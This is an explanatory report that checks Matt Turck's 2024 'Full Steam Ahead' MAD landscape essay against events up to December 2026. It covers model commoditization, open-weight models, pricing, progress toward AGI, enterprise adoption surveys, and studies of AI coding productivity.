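# Matt Turck's "Full Steam Ahead": the 2024 MAD landscape essay and how its claims held up

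## What is the 2024 MAD landscape essay, and how should it be read?

"Full Steam Ahead" is a long essay on the state of the AI industry in spring 2024. Matt Turck, a partner at the New York venture capital firm FirstMark, wrote it to accompany the tenth edition of the MAD landscape, a map of machine learning, AI and data (MAD) companies that he has published almost every year since 2012. Both came out around April 1, 2024, the date on Turck's *Announcing The 2024 MAD Landscape* (2024). Aman Kabeer and Katie Mills of FirstMark worked on the edition with him, as did Jonathan Grana of the company Go Fractional and Paolo Campos. Before becoming an investor, Turck co-founded TripleHop, a search software startup that Oracle bought, and he later helped start Bloomberg's venture arm, according to FirstMark.

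*Full Steam Ahead* (Turck, 2024) presents the map, then 24 themes, then a review of the year's financings, acquisitions and stock market listings. Earlier editions had tried to survey the whole field. Turck wrote that by 2024 AI was moving too fast and getting too much coverage for that, so he listed whatever was on his mind or kept coming up in conversation. He warned that some of the themes were "largely just questions or thought experiments," so those should not be read as predictions.

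### The map

The map runs from left to right, and Turck compares it to an assembly line. The left side has companies that collect, move and store data. The middle has analytics (tools for querying and charting data) and machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The right side has applications, the products that people use.

A phone company that wants to keep its customers might copy its billing records into a data warehouse such as Snowflake. An analyst then charts them in a tool such as Tableau, a model estimates which customers are about to leave, and an application shows those customers' names to a salesperson. Each step has many vendors of its own. The landscape also has sections for open source software, data sources and consultants. Data Phoenix (2024), an AI news site, counts seven broad categories in all.

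The first map, in 2012, had 139 logos. The 2023 edition had 1,416 and the 2024 edition 2,011, of which Turck counted 578 as new entrants. Even if no old logos were dropped, 1,416 plus 578 is only 1,994, which leaves 17 logos that Turck does not account for. The gap may exist because a company already on the map could gain another logo without being a new entrant. Turck (2023) explained in the previous edition that most logos stand for a single company, but that others stand for open source projects or individual products, and that the big cloud vendors appear in many boxes.

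An outside check found similar looseness. A blogger writing in Chinese scraped the interactive version of the map for *这是AI应用元年吗?* ("Is this the first year of AI applications?", 2024) and got 1,993 entries. OpenAI appeared five times under different names, each time with $14 billion in funding. Anyone adding up the map's funding figures would have to fix these duplicates first, as the blogger did.

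Turck says the landscape has so many logos because two waves of startups arrived back to back and few companies from the first had merged or closed. The first wave, in data infrastructure, lasted about ten years. It began with "Big Data" and ended with the modern data stack, a once-fashionable approach to assembling a company's data tools from several specialist vendors that had become less popular by 2024. The second wave was in AI, especially generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or code. Since most companies in this wave were very young, he was "liberal" about including them.

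The scraped data only partly fits this account. The blogger expected many companies founded since 2023 but found about 50, or roughly one entry in forty. This does not refute Turck, because the second wave also includes generative AI startups from 2021 and 2022. But Turck also gives another reason, relabeling, for some of the growth from 1,416 to 2,011 entries. He writes that every company selling applications had begun to call itself an AI company, and that this "drove the explosion of new logos" on the right side of the map.

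Most of the new boxes cover AI. "AI Observability" holds startups that test and monitor applications built on language models. "AI Developer Platforms" holds tools for training and running models, and "Local AI" holds open source software for running them on a developer's own machine. Turck also created "AI Safety & Security," which he defined as companies dealing with problems innate to language models, "from hallucination to ethics, regulatory compliance, etc." (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). This category covers safety products sold to businesses and has little to do with the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

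Turck also split the category for research laboratories into "Commercial AI Research" and "Nonprofit AI Research." The public quarrel between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had convinced him that the distinction was critical for companies building the underlying models.

A map this broad is open to the complaint that it has no boundary. An interviewer raised this with Turck on *Ep 59* (2024), an April 2024 podcast from dbt Labs, which sells data software, asking why the map includes applications at all if everybody claims to be an AI application. Turck replied that "data is a continuum" and that collecting, storing and analyzing it serve no purpose until someone builds an application that lets people do something. He had been tempted to split the map into several, but keeping it whole was "very much an editorial choice," made to show how the parts depend on each other. That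 is a fair reason to draw a single map, but it doesn't justify the count of companies, which can keep growing if the map has no boundary.

The next year, Turck and Kabeer (2025), in *Bubble and Build*, cut the map to about 1,150 logos "to make the map legible and, frankly, possible." They gave more room to the cloud giants and to leaders such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, spread the open source section across the rest of the map, and added sections for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. They kept "AI Safety & Security," and FirstMark's *The 2025 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (2025) shows a new box beside it for the governance of AI and agents.

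Two editors cut the number of logos to make the page readable, so the drop is not evidence that the shakeout Turck expected took place. The timing makes it easy to misread. On the podcast, the interviewer had asked what might bring 2,000 logos down to 1,500 within a year, and Turck talked about startups running out of cash and customers wanting fewer vendors. The number then fell well below 1,500.

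### What the essay argues

Turck concludes that "we are early in a paradigm shift," and his last line is "We're just getting started." He also thought the excitement had grown intense "to the point of feeling like an AI bubble," and he expected some kind of blowback. He saw no contradiction between these views, arguing that even if the technology stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still have years of work to do putting the existing models to use.

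The 24 themes come in no order, but they sort into five groups:

- Five themes deal with the older data business, including the rivalry between Snowflake and Databricks and the fate of the modern data stack.
- Seven deal with models and the companies behind them. Turck asks whether large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text that they can then generate and work with, are becoming commoditized, meaning so alike that customers choose mainly on price. He compares closed models, available only through their developer or its partners, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which he calls "open source." He also wonders whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time, will keep improving.
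- Seven deal with products and customers: how far big companies had got beyond trials, whether agents would work, and whether AI would kill software as a service (SaaS), the renting of software by subscription over the internet. The theme on "wrappers" belongs here too. A wrapper is a product built on another company's model, "thin" if it adds little and "thick" if it adds much.
- Four deal with money and chips. They cover the hype, Nvidia's share price, the size of venture capital funds, and the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Two terms matter for this group: capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets such as data centers and chips, and the compute-for-equity deal, in which an investor pays partly in computing services and so gets some of the money back as revenue.
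- One deals with AI and blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

### What it leaves out

A short list headed "Other topics we did not discuss here" follows the last theme. It has three entries: whether AI will kill us all ("doomers" versus "accelerationists"); regulation, privacy, ethics and deep fakes; and whether AI can only be made in San Francisco. The essay doesn't discuss the first anywhere else. It mentions regulation a few times in passing, mainly the claim that strict antitrust enforcement was making acquisitions harder.

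A reader commented that the essay left out China, where Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were "certainly moving fast," and the possible effects of AI regulation and copyright rulings on investment. The reader suggested that these might have been topics 25 and 26. The essay does mention China, but only briefly. In its theme on big technology companies, it goes through the deals made by Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, then adds, "Then there is everything happening in China."

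AIport's *The 2024 MAD Landscape* (2024) made the same criticism, finding that many if not most Asian AI companies were missing from the map, among them Huawei, Xiaomi and Naver. AIport, which had just released its own global map, still called the work "top-notch". Turck had acknowledged the problem a year earlier in a disclaimer to the 2023 edition, which says that its makers are American venture capitalists who probably overemphasize American startups and underemphasize Asia, Latin America and Africa. By the end of 2025, the map included Qwen and Hunyuan, the model families of Alibaba and Tencent.

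Otherwise, the reception was warm and not very critical. Data Phoenix summarized the essay and highly recommended it. The technology entrepreneur Bruno Aziza (2024) interviewed Turck for a VentureBeat guest post and marveled that the map had grown fourteenfold.

### The author's interest

In *MAD Blog*, Turck introduces himself as an investor in young software, data and AI startups who also writes about the field. The essay marks five names with an asterisk: Dataiku, Synthesia, Bittensor, SurrealDB and Trace. It doesn't explain the asterisk, which almost certainly flags FirstMark's own holdings, as is customary among investors who blog. FirstMark's *Matt Turck* page from that spring lists Dataiku and Synthesia among his investments. The other three aren't on it, though a partner's page may not include everything a firm owns.

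The essay criticizes none of the five. It cites Synthesia, which makes AI video for corporate training, as an example of a quick win for big companies, and Bittensor as an example of a crypto project with "noticeable acceleration."

Readers can easily discount Turck's praise for his portfolio companies, but it is harder to judge his forecasts when they favor the kinds of companies he invests in. In the theme on wrappers, he argues that startups built on someone else's model can last if they pick a narrow problem and become "full stack," handling both the application and much of the technical work beneath it. On the dbt Labs podcast, he said that he gravitates toward such companies as an investor. He may simply invest in what he believes, but readers should still want outside evidence before accepting the claim.

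The essay's gloomy passages deserve more trust than its cheerful ones, because a venture capitalist gains little by telling founders that prices look like a bubble or that many startups will fail. Turck wrote about the deaths of startups even though he said on the podcast that talking about them made him "somewhat uncomfortable."

### Telling forecasts from questions

Seventeen of the 24 theme headings contain a question mark, so a reader has to sort Turck's sentences into three kinds before judging, in December 2026, whether he was right.

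Some of Turck's claims are observations about the spring of 2024 or the year before. For example, he reports that OpenAI had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year). OpenAI's later revenue doesn't affect whether that claim was accurate when he published it.

Other claims in the essay are forecasts. Turck wrote of generative AI in large companies that "we're probably talking about a 3-5 year deployment cycle, rather than one." Counted from the essay's publication, that cycle would end between spring 2027 and spring 2029.

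The essay includes many open questions, such as "Will OpenAI and Microsoft break up?" Turck lists reasons for each company to want more distance from the other and asks at what point they would conclude that they were more competitors than partners. He doesn't predict an answer, so what happened between them afterward can't show that he was right or wrong.

The headings alone are not enough for this sorting. "Is NVIDIA overvalued?" is worded as another open question, but the discussion under it ends with a line beginning "Our take" that contains two predictions: possible downward pressure on Nvidia in the short to medium term, and an "incredibly bright" long term for makers of AI chips. These predictions cover different periods, so they need separate verdicts.

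This report gives each forecast one of four verdicts. A forecast is borne out if events up to December 2026 match it, and wrong if they contradict it. It is still open if the period it covers has not ended or the evidence so far is mixed. It is too vague to score if no event could have settled it, as with Turck's remark that AI and crypto together are "an interesting area to watch."

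## Was the essay right about competition between models, open and closed?

Investors had put billions of dollars into companies that train language models. By spring 2024, Turck wrote, everyone was asking whether that money was being wasted on products that would soon be interchangeable. He argued that models might become commodities because no model kept a performance lead for long, open-weight models were catching up with closed ones, and customers could easily switch between models.

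Turck then argued that the companies might do well anyway, as the big cloud providers have. On his account, Amazon, Microsoft and Google attract customers with tools and applications, but make their money from computing and storage that barely differ between providers. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold applications and developer tools on top of their models, so they could do the same.

### How long a model keeps its lead

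In April 2024 Turck ranked Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro 1.5 above GPT-4, and GPT-4 above Gemini 1.0 Ultra. He wrote that the order seemed to change every few weeks, and it still does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine tests into a single score. On October 27, 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model first with 59, though only selected users could try it. By November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) showed Anthropic first again with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's model third.

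Which model ranks first also depends on who does the testing. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design and law. On Arena, where people choose between answers from unnamed models, Google's Carbon led in mid-November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Within one month, three rankings put three different companies first. Turck's claim that no model builds a durable advantage has held up.

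The leading companies have lasted much better than their models. The four models in Turck's 2024 ranking came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and so did the top three in November 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place in April 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) ("Can Gemini 4 Carbon save Google's face?"), before OpenAI and Anthropic passed it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that Google went more than seven months without a new closed model above its cheaper Flash line, then released one that scored 23 points higher than its predecessor. A company that can recover like that has some lasting advantage, presumably in chips, data, staff or cash.

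The leading models also differ more than the word "commodity" implies. In the October index, Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. When GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the facts to answer a question, it guesses 59% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The average cost of a task varied more than thirteenfold among the ten best models. However, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost, which could make the more expensive model harder to sell.

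### Whether customers switch

Turck wrote that customers faced very few switching costs beyond the trouble of working with a model that gives different results. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tested something close to this on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send each request to whichever model they like. According to Eastwood's summary, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (chunks of text roughly a word long) and took nearly 96% of the revenue from May to September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open models. Nagle attributed some of this to misconceptions about open models, but thought some of the reluctance was sound, because companies build a lot around the model they already have and moving it is costly.

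OpenRouter's users did later move to open-weight models, which generated 69.1% of the tokens in a 2026 snapshot from the investor Tunguz. But if 2025 prices still applied, closed models would collect about 78% of the revenue. OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of spending on running models, and it attracts the developers most willing to switch. For everyone else, it's still unclear whether switching is as easy as Turck claimed.

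### Revenue

Turck gave OpenAI's annualized revenue as $2 billion and reported that Anthropic was forecasting $850 million for 2024. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts their combined revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. That is about 35 times the sum of Turck's figures, although the sum mixes a run rate with a calendar-year forecast. Anthropic, much the smaller of the two in 2024, had annualized revenue of around $65 billion by September 2026.

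Turck correctly forecast that these companies had "an immense business opportunity in front of them." But revenue alone doesn't show that models have avoided becoming commodities, since oil is a commodity and oil companies sell a great deal of it. Commodity sellers struggle to keep high margins, and Turck cited press reports that Anthropic was paying more than half its revenue to cloud providers.

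In December 2025, the technology analyst Evans (2025) argued that a leading model gives its maker no defensible advantage: "with the right engineers and a billion dollars, anyone can make one." In his view, OpenAI had a laboratory as good as anyone else's, a brand, and 800 million users who mostly visited once a week and could easily leave. He argued that high margins won't last if models remain commodities.

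Evans's own newsletter complicates this. He notes that Microsoft and Amazon had tried for three years to get into the top ten of a model leaderboard and failed, while the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had just made it. Xiaomi's success supports his argument, but Microsoft and Amazon failed despite having far more than a billion dollars and plenty of engineers. The growth since then also counts against him, but only in part, because much of it came from Anthropic's coding and agent work, and his doubts about loyalty concerned people who chat with ChatGPT. That growth doesn't affect his point about long-run margins.

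The companies also seem to have prospered in a different way from the one in Turck's cloud analogy. Anthropic sells tools, such as its coding program Claude Code, but it also charges a premium for the model. In coding tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an average task cost $15.47 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $6.86 with Google's Neon, which scored about the same.

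### The smaller developers

Turck thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had "reached escape velocity" and that Mistral might soon join them. He wrote that it was too early to judge many others. He asked whether the troubles at Inflection and Stability AI showed that second-tier companies found it harder to win customers. The table lists the main events through 2025 for nine of the smaller developers he named.

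| Developer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024, just before the essay; the rest turned to software for businesses |
| Adept | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team in June 2024 and licensed its technology |
| Mistral | Stayed independent; the chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025 |
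| Cohere | Stayed independent and concentrated on companies and governments |
| AI21 | Kept releasing its own Jamba models and added software for planning multi-step tasks |
| Imbue | Moved from training large models to tools for programmers who use coding agents |
| 01.AI | Stopped training the largest models by early 2025 and began selling business software built on DeepSeek's |
| Stability AI | Got new owners and a new chief executive in June 2024, then courted the film, music and advertising industries |
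| Aleph Alpha | Left the race in large models in 2024 to sell software that helps companies and governments use AI |

Five of the nine lost their leaders to a bigger company or gave up on training large general models. So the answer to Turck's question was mostly yes, though he never committed to saying so. His "perhaps" about Mistral is too vague to score. None of the nine made a model that led any test in the October 2026 index. The leading models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot, a Chinese startup that doesn't appear in the essay.

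### OpenAI and Microsoft

Turck asked whether OpenAI and Microsoft would break up, and whether OpenAI would want to run on other clouds. The two companies remained partners on looser terms. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and instead received the right to match rival offers. An October 2025 agreement ended that right. It left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The next month OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud.

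By then Microsoft had also invested in Anthropic, and in December 2025 Amazon, an early backer of Anthropic, was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, as Evans noted. OpenAI and Microsoft competed for years while remaining partners.

Turck appears to overstate Azure's size and understate its growth. He wrote that Azure revenue grew 24% to reach $33 billion in a quarter. Microsoft reported 24% growth and $33.7 billion in revenue for the last quarter of 2023, but those figures were for Microsoft Cloud, a larger total that includes Office subscriptions. Azure grew 30%, and Microsoft didn't publish Azure's revenue in dollars at that time.

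### How far behind open models are

Turck's first example of an open model that was "quickly catching up" was Llama 3. Meta released it on April 18, 2024, more than two weeks after the essay came out, so he can't have based this on public test results. He may have meant Llama 2, which he mentions elsewhere.

Open models have been catching up with closed ones, but they haven't drawn level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. These lags show no clear trend. A lag also grows while closed developers keep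 releasing models and open ones don't, and Kimi's had reached 93 days by December 3.

Other measurements do show the gap shrinking. Eastwood, citing Nagle and Yue, reports that the time open models needed to catch up fell from 27 weeks to 13 in a year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era begins when a closed laboratory makes an advance. Others then work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance. The paper reports that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before.

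These findings can all be true. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long rivals take to catch up with the first closed model of an era, while Raschka compares each open model with the best closed models at the time. Rivals may copy each advance faster and still trail by the same few months, because the leaders keep improving.

The choice of tests also makes a large difference. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that most of the score came from tests with private questions or answers for the first time, and the open-weight gap jumped from 3 points to 12. One possible reason is that open developers had tuned their models to the public tests, but the new index also has more hard science tasks, where open models do badly. In computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for the best Chinese models than Raschka did.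 Turck was right if he meant that open models would soon reproduce any given level of performance, but it is still unclear whether they are closing in on the leaders.

### Too many models, few winners

Turck complained of inflation in open source AI, with hundreds of thousands of models available, many of them toys. He predicted that the market would correct itself, leaving a few successful projects with most of the support from big technology companies. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Of the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, 2,875, or about one in 300, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

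Downloads are skewed as Turck predicted, although that was a safe forecast to make about anything people download from the internet. His prediction about who would support the winners is harder to check, and downloads have spread out among developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022 and far less afterward, while the share going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Many of these developers are hobbyists and small groups who shrink or adapt a big company's model and post the result.

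The essay also predicted that customers would combine big and small models, open and closed. In a survey of developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also reports that open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 points less often than closed ones. GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, sells a coding tool that divides the work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and scores two points below Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task. The forecast held up at least for open and closed models, but the survey figures don't separate big models from small ones.

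### China and Meta

Turck didn't anticipate that the best open models would come from China. He named Meta, Mistral, Google and Databricks as the forces in open source AI, and his only example of a Chinese model developer was 01.AI. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese organizations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. By August 2026, Mozilla reports, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese models with open weights. Raschka puts the best Chinese open model three months ahead of the best American one. Turck wasn't wrong, since he made no forecast about China, but his account would not have led a reader in 2024 to watch the companies that later made the best open models.

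Meta was Turck's main example of a giant that might undercut everyone by going "full hog on open source AI." Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and that July Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta has since launched a new family of models called Muse, and one of them, Muse Wonder, came third in the Arena vote in November 2026, far above any Chinese model. But the top American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Amazon's, not Meta's.

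### The race to the bottom on price

Turck saw "the early phase of a race to the bottom on the price side." He was right about the price of a fixed level of ability. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months. Large drops now happen within weeks. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

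Turck gave much of the credit to companies that run open models for a fee, and that business has become very large. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March 2026.

Prices for the newest models have not collapsed. When Turck was writing, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output for GPT-4 Turbo, then its best model. GPT-6 Astra started at $10 and $50, which was 2.5 times the price of the model before it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its successor costs $8 and $40. Google charges much less for Neon, $3 and $15, so there is real competition among the top models, but it has not made them all cheap. Even open models can become more expensive, as when DeepSeek raised its output prices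 by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. The forecast was right about the price of a fixed level of ability but wrong about the price of the best model on sale. This helps explain how revenue could soar while prices collapsed, since customers kept moving up to newer and more expensive models.

### AGI or a plateau

Turck called it "almost a sacrilegious question" whether generative AI was heading for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, or for a plateau. He relayed two reasons to expect a slowdown, without saying whether he agreed. Developers might run out of data and computing power for their models. Even if they didn't, AGI would require reasoning, which on this view language models can't do. He predicted that people would treat GPT-5 as a "bellwether of the overall pace of progress."

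OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. It was far better than GPT-4, but the improvement felt small because OpenAI had released several strong models in between. The software that chose which version of the model would answer each question broke down on the first day. Users protested at losing an older model they liked, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. Many commentators wrongly concluded that progress was slowing.

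The opposite happened the next year. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Progress was similarly fast outside mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

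The argument that language models can't reason has failed. The argument about resources has held up little better, partly because developers found things to scale up other than training text. Todd lists three: training by trial and reward, giving a model longer to work on each answer, and building software that lets models act as agents.

Many people shared Turck's caution, and many were slower than he was to see what was coming. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. AI experts also underestimated AI, though by less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The result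 supports Todd's own 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also lists his misses, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium ones by the end of 2027.

None of this means AGI has arrived. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to test whether the models could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that they could "not yet" do so.

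## Did companies adopt generative AI at the pace the essay expected?

Turck doubted that 2023 had been as big a year for business AI as it looked. Large companies had mostly paid for trials and easy wins, often from budgets set aside for experiments. He wondered how many executives had a real problem to solve and how many just didn't want to look slow. Consumers were signing up for AI apps and then dropping them. Turck wrote that the biggest winners so far were perhaps the consultants, with Accenture reportedly taking in $2 billion in fees for AI work in a year.

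Because of these doubts, he forecast that the world's 2,000 or so largest companies would take three to five years to deploy generative AI. They still had to find uses for it, choose tools, hire scarce engineers, guard against hallucinations and work out whether it paid. Three uses had caught on early: coding assistants, search and summaries of a company's own documents, and chatbots for customer service. The earliest date in his forecast is spring 2027, but surveys already show whether companies are on schedule.

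### How many companies and workers use AI

Published adoption rates for 2026 range from 25% to nearly 90%, mainly because they count different things. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they used any kind of AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the share at 25.0% in December. This figure counts all firms equally regardless of size, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

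The Census Bureau also changed its question partway through the series. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services," a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. It then began asking about AI used in "any business function." Allen's growth figures imply that the rate under the old wording rose from about 6% to 10% in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording it was about 18% by December. Some of the rise from 6% in 2024 to 25% in 2026 is therefore due to the new wording rather than wider adoption.

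Other surveys question workers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 32% at least a few times a week. The Real-Time Population Survey, summarized in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026), comes closest to Turck's subject because it asks only about generative AI. The highest rates come from the consulting firm McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people at all levels about the organizations they work for in its survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

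| What the survey counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using any AI (Census Bureau) | about 6% (September) | about 10% (September, old wording); 18% (December, new wording) | 25% (December) |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs (Real-Time Population Survey) | 31% (November) | 41% (November) | 45% (May) |
| US employees using AI daily (Gallup) | 4% | 8% | 16% (August) |
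| Respondents whose organization uses AI in at least one function (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 72%, then 78% | 88% | 89% |

Gallup's figure for daily use has grown fastest. It doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, and then doubled again. McKinsey's rate can't rise much further, and it counts a company as an adopter even if only one department uses the technology.

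Large companies matter most for Turck's forecast. In May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that by December, more than half of establishments above that size expected to be using it within six months. McKinsey's measure is closer to deployment. Among respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 54% said their organization was scaling AI across the enterprise, meaning that it had moved past trials, compared with about one-third of those from smaller organizations.

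Two years after the essay, roughly half of the large organizations in McKinsey's sample were past the pilot stage. Turck was right that one year would not be enough. The upper part of his forecast is still open, and it may be hard to judge even in 2029 because he never defined the end of the cycle.

Businesses themselves at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. Their answers to the Census Bureau in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government working paper cited by TechInformed (2026). By late 2025 their predictions were close. In December 2026 actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

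AI still takes up little of the working day. According to Nordqvist, generative AI accounted for 6.3% of work hours in May 2026 and saved an estimated 2.2%. Only 14% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Frequent users reported spending less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

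Companies are spending more seriously on AI, as Turck expected when he wrote that they were moving it into their ordinary operating budgets. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 28% of respondents' organizations spend more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI. The three early uses Turck described have also lasted. Companies most often scale agents in IT, software engineering and knowledge management, which covers the search-and-summary work he described. Service operations, which include customer support, are among the functions where respondents most often report lower costs.

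### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Companies have gone furthest with generative AI in coding, which researchers can measure better than most office work because programmers' tools log every change. Two studies from 2026 used such logs and seem at first to disagree.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepted) per engineer. The researchers had records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

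Early adopters were already unusually productive, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' benefit. He and his colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. To remove trends that affected everyone, they used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a comparison group.

The company approached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the company gave the order. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice, until the gain tied to AI use reached about 50%. That is well short of the doubling in the company's raw numbers. Even the 50% is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger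 than before, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The gains were large in codebases started since 2022 and barely visible in old ones, which is a problem for a bank or an airline that runs on decades-old software. Each reviewer also had to check about twice as many changes. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the code than people did, and the people increasingly approved changes without comment. Even so, developers have so far reversed or repaired accepted changes no more often than before. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

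Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones who hadn't and followed both groups over time. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

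Much less of this reached users. Finished releases rose by only about 30%, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches. For the conversational tools, Quartz (2026) reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in code submitted for review and 20% in releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use.

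Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that software passes through a chain of steps, and people still do several of them, such as deciding what to build, checking that it works and approving its release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. In the standard production formula with that value and equal weights for AI and human work, multiplying AI's contribution by 2.8 raises output by about 24%, and no amount of further AI could push the gain past 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the calculation shows how a 180% increase at one step can shrink to around 30% at the end.

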